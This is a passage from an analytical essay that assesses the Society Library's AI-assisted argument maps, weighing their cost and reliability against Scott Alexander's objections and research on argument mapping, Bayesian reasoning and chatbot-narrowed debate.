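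The cost of running the models is harder to estimate, because Joyce hasn't published a budget. In *Discourse Integrity Map Project*, Pateman-Brown (2026) describes mapping the British and American debate over wealth taxes alone, using Claude. She planned to process 31 recorded debates, but her credits ran out after Claude had extracted 456 claims from 17 of them. The remaining 14 included events at the London School of Economics, where she expected stronger evidence and longer chains of reasoning. Her map lacks arguments because of its budget, much as work on the Diablo Canyon map stopped when its grant ended.

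Pateman-Brown found that processing costs rose in proportion to the amount of material. A map of 58,620 nodes has nearly 130 times as many items as her 456 claims, although her costs also included having the model look for rhetorical tricks. The cost of linking claims can rise faster than the amount of material unless the software clusters them first.

Models can read many documents at once, so human review would probably determine how quickly a map is ready. Five full-time reviewers spending two minutes on each node would need about ten weeks to review a map ten times as large. That is slow for the "real time libraries" Joyce hoped for in 2022. Keeping a finished map up to date would take much less work, since one reviewer could check 100 new nodes a day in a little over three hours.

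The Society Library could also estimate its error rate without reviewing every node. If two people each independently checked the same 400 randomly chosen nodes, at two minutes per node, they would spend about 27 hours in total. If they found errors in 5% of the sample, the rate for the whole map would probably be between 3% and 7%. This would give readers a first published figure for the reliability of the existing nodes, though it wouldn't reveal missing arguments.

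## Whether very large maps are useful: Scott Alexander's objections and Joyce's replies

Even an accurate map might not help anyone make a decision. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and awards grants through it, argued in May 2026 that projects to map arguments are doomed. His post, *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, is about grant applications for such projects, which he always turns down. He says he has seen a dozen of these projects fail. The post doesn't mention the Society Library.

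Joyce wrote her essay as a reply to Alexander's post. The essay has no date, but she calls the post recent, so she probably published her reply in May or soon afterwards. She had Claude imitate Alexander's style "for fun", so the claims are hers but some of the jokes and comparisons may be Claude's.

### Joyce's case

Her argument has three premises:

- A large public dispute contains more claims, evidence and objections than anyone can hold in mind.
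- A map that links all of these to their sources lets other people check the inquiry behind it.
- Language models make maps of this size affordable.

She concludes that the maps are worth building for people who have to make decisions, even if the people arguing never look at them.

Alexander guesses that maps might help people with poor working memory and would only complicate things for everyone else. Joyce answers that everyone's working memory is poor by this standard, which is why people write things down and engineers draw schematics. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical limit of four to seven items for visual working memory, so Joyce is right that working memory is limited. But this only shows that people need some kind of written record, which could also be a well-organised report.

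The premise about checking also needs a qualification. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) describes researchers mapping a scientific dispute by hand. They expected different analysts to reconstruct the same text differently, so each researcher first analyzed it independently, and they kept the original wording instead of paraphrasing. The Society Library paraphrases, so its readers need the attached quotations even more.

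### Whether real arguments fit into a map

Alexander's main example is the claim that COVID-19 lockdowns hurt the economy. He thinks the accurate version is that certain measures hurt certain economic indicators in certain situations, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Even that doesn't show lockdowns are bad. To conclude that, someone would have to estimate the size of the harm, add the other harms, compare them with the benefits of a specific lockdown and have a theory of what makes an outcome good. A critic could still reject the calculation by arguing that lockdowns violate civil rights, whatever their benefits. Alexander thinks a diagram with an arrow from "lockdowns hurt the economy" to "lockdowns are bad" would make people's thinking far worse.

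Joyce replies that a map is meant to hold all these further questions, each as a node with its own evidence, objections and sub-questions. She also objects that Alexander discusses only links from premises to conclusions, while the Society Library has more than 20 relations. She names eight, shown here with invented examples from the lockdown debate.

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| supports | "Restaurants lost most of their income" supports "The lockdown hurt the economy." |
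| refutes | "Spending collapsed before the lockdown began" refutes "Spending was normal until the lockdown." |
| qualifies | "The damage was mostly in services" qualifies "The lockdown hurt the economy." |
| is evidence for | Card-payment records are evidence for "Spending fell in April." |
| is a counterexample to | A region that locked down without losing jobs is a counterexample to "Lockdowns always cost jobs." |
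| presupposes | "The lockdown cost more than it was worth" presupposes "We can compare lives with income." |
| is the contrapositive of | "If a policy is acceptable, it respects civil rights" is the contrapositive of "If a policy violates civil rights, it is unacceptable." |
| makes less probable | "The virus was already widespread" makes less probable "The lockdown prevented most infections." |

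These relations address much of the objection. An analyst can use "qualifies" to attach Alexander's careful wording to the crude claim, and "presupposes" to show the theory of value behind a cost-benefit argument. The analyst can also give the civil rights objection its own branch. However, a council member who read every node would still have to decide how to weigh a closed business against a prevented death.

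Alexander expected some people to respond by adding more circles to the diagram. He thinks this would help a little but still mislead, because it presents a probable conclusion as if it followed logically. It also encourages people to attack one link, name a fallacy and claim to have won. With enough circles, he suspects, users would be struggling against the method instead of benefiting from it.

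Joyce accepts that her maps are unwieldy. The Diablo Canyon map is too large to show on one screen, which she says is because the dispute is that large. This doesn't explain how anyone would read the map. When Wang and colleagues showed ten people small diagrams of an AI system's reasoning, some complained of too many nodes. One suggested three to four layers with three to five nodes in each, or at most 20 nodes. The Diablo Canyon map has nearly 300 times as many.

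Software can hide most of a map and open one branch at a time. But Joyce doesn't expect most people to read the map at all. Her main solution is for the Society Library to turn it into a report, draft legislation, a chatbot or a "decision-making model", and to keep the map available as a record of the inquiry. This is practical, but someone who reads only the report has to trust its author's choice of what to include, unless they follow the links back to the map. Joyce sees the same problem in Wikipedia.

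### Weighing evidence

Alexander also argues that disagreements rarely depend on one side having a false fact or committing a fallacy, and that people who are shown to be wrong about a fact usually keep arguing on other grounds. He describes a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest it came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, while others distrust theoretical arguments and expect slow change.

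Joyce concedes nearly all of this. She agrees that disagreement is often about frames instead of facts, that named fallacies are usually a distraction, and that the crux is usually how to weigh different kinds of evidence. She also accepts that no map will change the mind of someone who doesn't want to change it. She thinks these points count only against using maps to settle arguments, which the Society Library doesn't try to do.

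A map could still show people that they disagree because of how they weigh the evidence. The panel's disagreement could become a question about how often theoretical arguments have predicted sudden change, with historical cases on both sides. *OmouAI* (2026) introduces a system that combines language models with formal methods for representing arguments. Like Alexander, it describes policy questions as disputes between parties who "weigh the same evidence differently", but it treats this as a reason to build such tools.

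A map needs probabilities to show how far readers can rely on a conclusion. According to Foresight Institute, the Society Library's maps left them out in 2023, but Joyce writes that the software can now express them. However, writing "70% likely" in a node is much simpler than having software recalculate a conclusion whenever a premise changes. Joyce writes that the maps could "potentially" support computation, so the software probably records probabilities without calculating much from them.

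Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, built a system that does the calculation. It uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows carry probabilities, so that evidence about one node changes the probability of others. One of their training problems concerns a swimmer accused of doping. About 1% of swimmers take banned drugs, and the test catches 95% of those who do but also flags 2% of those who don't. After one positive test, the probability that she cheated is:

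(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 32%

A second positive test raises the probability that the swimmer is guilty to about 96%. Then her doctor confirms that she took a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to about 49%. A map without numbers would show two test results supporting the charge and one fact weakening it. A reader couldn't tell whether she was probably guilty or about as likely to be innocent.

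Initial experiments suggested that BARD helps people solve problems like this one. A policy dispute would be much harder to model. If a claim depends on five others, each either true or false, a full probability table needs 32 entries (2⁵), one for each combination. With ten claims, it needs 1,024. Someone has to supply these numbers, and people who weigh evidence differently will supply different ones.

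Joyce replies that people could use their own weights. If supporters and opponents of Diablo Canyon each entered their estimates and the same policy came out well under both sets, they could adopt it without settling their disagreement. She calls this "scaled democratic reasoning" and is seeking grants to develop it. It is the most interesting use she proposes for a very large map, but she doesn't report having tried it.

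### Who would use a map

Joyce thinks Alexander's strongest objection is that few people want a tool like this. Alexander compares it to a dating app, which is useless until enough compatible people join, and thinks logical accuracy will attract even fewer people than the promise of sex. In his view, people online take quick shots at their opponents, which sometimes lead to arguments they didn't set out to have. He thinks even someone who wants to persuade others will find formal mapping inefficient.

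Research on online deliberation supports Alexander. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of the field, found that argument maps restrict social interaction and can be hard to learn. In one study it covers, users needed a lot of help from moderators to enter their ideas in the required form, and ordinary conversation moved off the platform.

Joyce agrees that people arguing on Twitter won't use her maps. She compares a map to a trial record, which is for the judge, the jury and later readers more than for the lawyers. Her intended readers include council members, policy analysts, mediators, students and undecided people. They don't need an opponent to be online, so the dating-app problem goes away. The learning problem is also smaller if analysts and models build the map. But Joyce still needs readers, and she says elsewhere in the essay that people will only do this kind of inquiry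 "when forced", as students are with homework.

She lists several users and interested organisations:

- a mediator who brought in the Society Library to help cities make ballot decisions
- a senator and a think tank that asked which policy they should pass
- more than 30 university students who learned its methods
- university libraries that asked to offer its mapping software
- the Internet Archive, which recruited it to help build Democracy's Library
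- OpenAI's policy team, which asked for maps
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which asked for a presentation of its methods

This is good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of use, since people can ask for a map or a presentation without relying on it. A web search found no account of the OpenAI or xAI contacts from anyone but Joyce.

The city work is slightly better documented. FWD50's *More logical decisions in local gov* (2021), the notice for a talk by Joyce, describes a divided city council that used one of her organisation's decision-making models. It doesn't name the city or the decision. Civic Tech Field Guide's *city level decision making tool* (2024), a directory entry, calls the method "micro-voting" and explains that it breaks a decision into smaller positions and arguments. The entry quotes an unnamed person praising the tool as "mindset shattering" and includes no measured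 results.

If micro-voting means that members vote on each part, it can produce a decision that most of them oppose. Suppose three council members agree that a plant should stay open only if it is both safe and affordable.

| Member | Safe? | Affordable? | Keep it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The plant stays open if the vote is on the parts, but closes if the vote is on the decision. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Even with a better map, a council would need to choose in advance which vote counts.

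### Whether anything like it has caught on

Alexander's last objection is that people have argued for two thousand years and no tool of this kind has succeeded. The nearest example he can think of is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions, and it doesn't change the format of an argument.

Joyce says she has made or studied about 168 such projects and agrees with Alexander about most of them. But she thinks the method is ancient. Socrates drew out the implications of a definition until he found a contradiction, and Thomas Aquinas arranged the *Summa Theologica* as objections and replies. Aristotle thought that puzzling over both sides of a question makes the truth easier to detect. These examples show that people have long found it useful to set out objections in order, but they are all in prose, so they don't show that readers benefit from thousands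 of linked nodes.

Her better example is Wikipedia, which she admits isn't an argument map. Volunteers built a sourced reference work on contested subjects, and it became the first place many people look. Its success suggests that a library of arguments could find readers without attracting people who want to argue. But Wikipedia gives readers a short summary, which is what Joyce wants to move beyond. In 2022 she said on The Jim Rutt Show that she had approached people at Wikipedia about adding a page for every claim, and had made no progress.

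### Whether maps improve judgement

The best evidence for argument mapping comes from teaching. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied 105 Princeton students who spent a 12-week seminar diagramming arguments from philosophy papers. By the end, the students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. A comparison group of 56 students improved by about 0.5 questions. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a course.

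The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, and the comparison group had no equally intensive training in argument without diagrams, so the benefit may have come from the teaching rather than the diagrams. The students also made the maps themselves, spending about five and a half hours a week on problem sets. If their reasoning improved because of that work, a council member who reads a map made by a language model will miss most of the benefit. The result is much stronger evidence for Joyce's training of students than for her automated maps.

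Wang and colleagues tested ready-made maps. Their 204 participants answered a logic puzzle, saw an AI system's reasoning and could then change their answer. Some saw the reasoning as an argument map, and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. The AI's answer was wrong for a third of the puzzles.

On hard verbal puzzles, people who saw maps followed the AI's wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often and corrected them about 18 points more often. The maps made no difference on easy verbal puzzles. The benefit was concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. On visual puzzles, maps made people worse at correcting the AI.

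The maps helped people with the verbal puzzles, but people rated them less satisfying and less usable than text. This fits both Joyce's claim that maps help careful readers find errors and Alexander's claim that most people won't want them. But unlike policy disputes, each puzzle had one right answer and a small map. In 2022, Joyce told Rutt that she wanted to measure whether reading opposing views in a map is less aggravating and polarising than arguing with an opponent, but her essay includes no such measurement. A useful trial would give people facing a real decision either a map or a written brief drawn from the same sources, and compare what each group overlooked.

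### Why not ask a chatbot?

A council member could also ask a chatbot the question and get an answer within minutes. Joyce told Rutt in 2022 that an AI system which settles a debate "behind the scenes" gives people one answer, whereas a map shows them the different answers people hold, with the evidence for each. In her essay she adds that people have to direct a chatbot without knowing what they have yet to discover, though she expects this to change.

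Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found good evidence that chatbots narrow a debate. They compared 1,039 short essays by people in 195 New York Times debates with essays on the same questions by five leading language models. 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models advised keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Nine human writers made a much wider range of arguments, including one about religious purification.

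The models did better when asked for variety. A typical model then recovered about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together recovered 73.9%. Together, they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by one person. A map built from documents should do better on rare arguments if its research agents find the right documents. However, the models in this test received only the question, whereas a chatbot that searches the web first can read many of the same sources as the Society Library.

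A chatbot can also present both sides if asked. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model. An exploratory analysis found that those who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. But the study found no evidence that people working with the model did better than the model alone.

Joyce's stronger argument is that a map leaves a trail people can inspect. *OmouAI* similarly complains that language models often produce fluent text without exposing their reasoning, so people can't reliably contest the result. Many chatbots now cite their sources, which partly addresses this problem, but they still give different people different answers, and a correction in one person's chat doesn't reach anyone else. In a public map, two council members can look at the same node, dispute it and see how it has changed.

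A shared record can also spread errors. Joyce told Rutt that she had experimented with editing Wikipedia pages and found she could make Google's top answer wrong. A chatbot that relied on her maps would have the same weakness, though its users could trace a bad answer to a particular node and source.

Joyce would be content to let language models replace her maps once the models are reliable and others can audit their work. She is still unsure whether the companies that own the models will have an incentive to build such a system, and what they might do with the trust they would gain from it.
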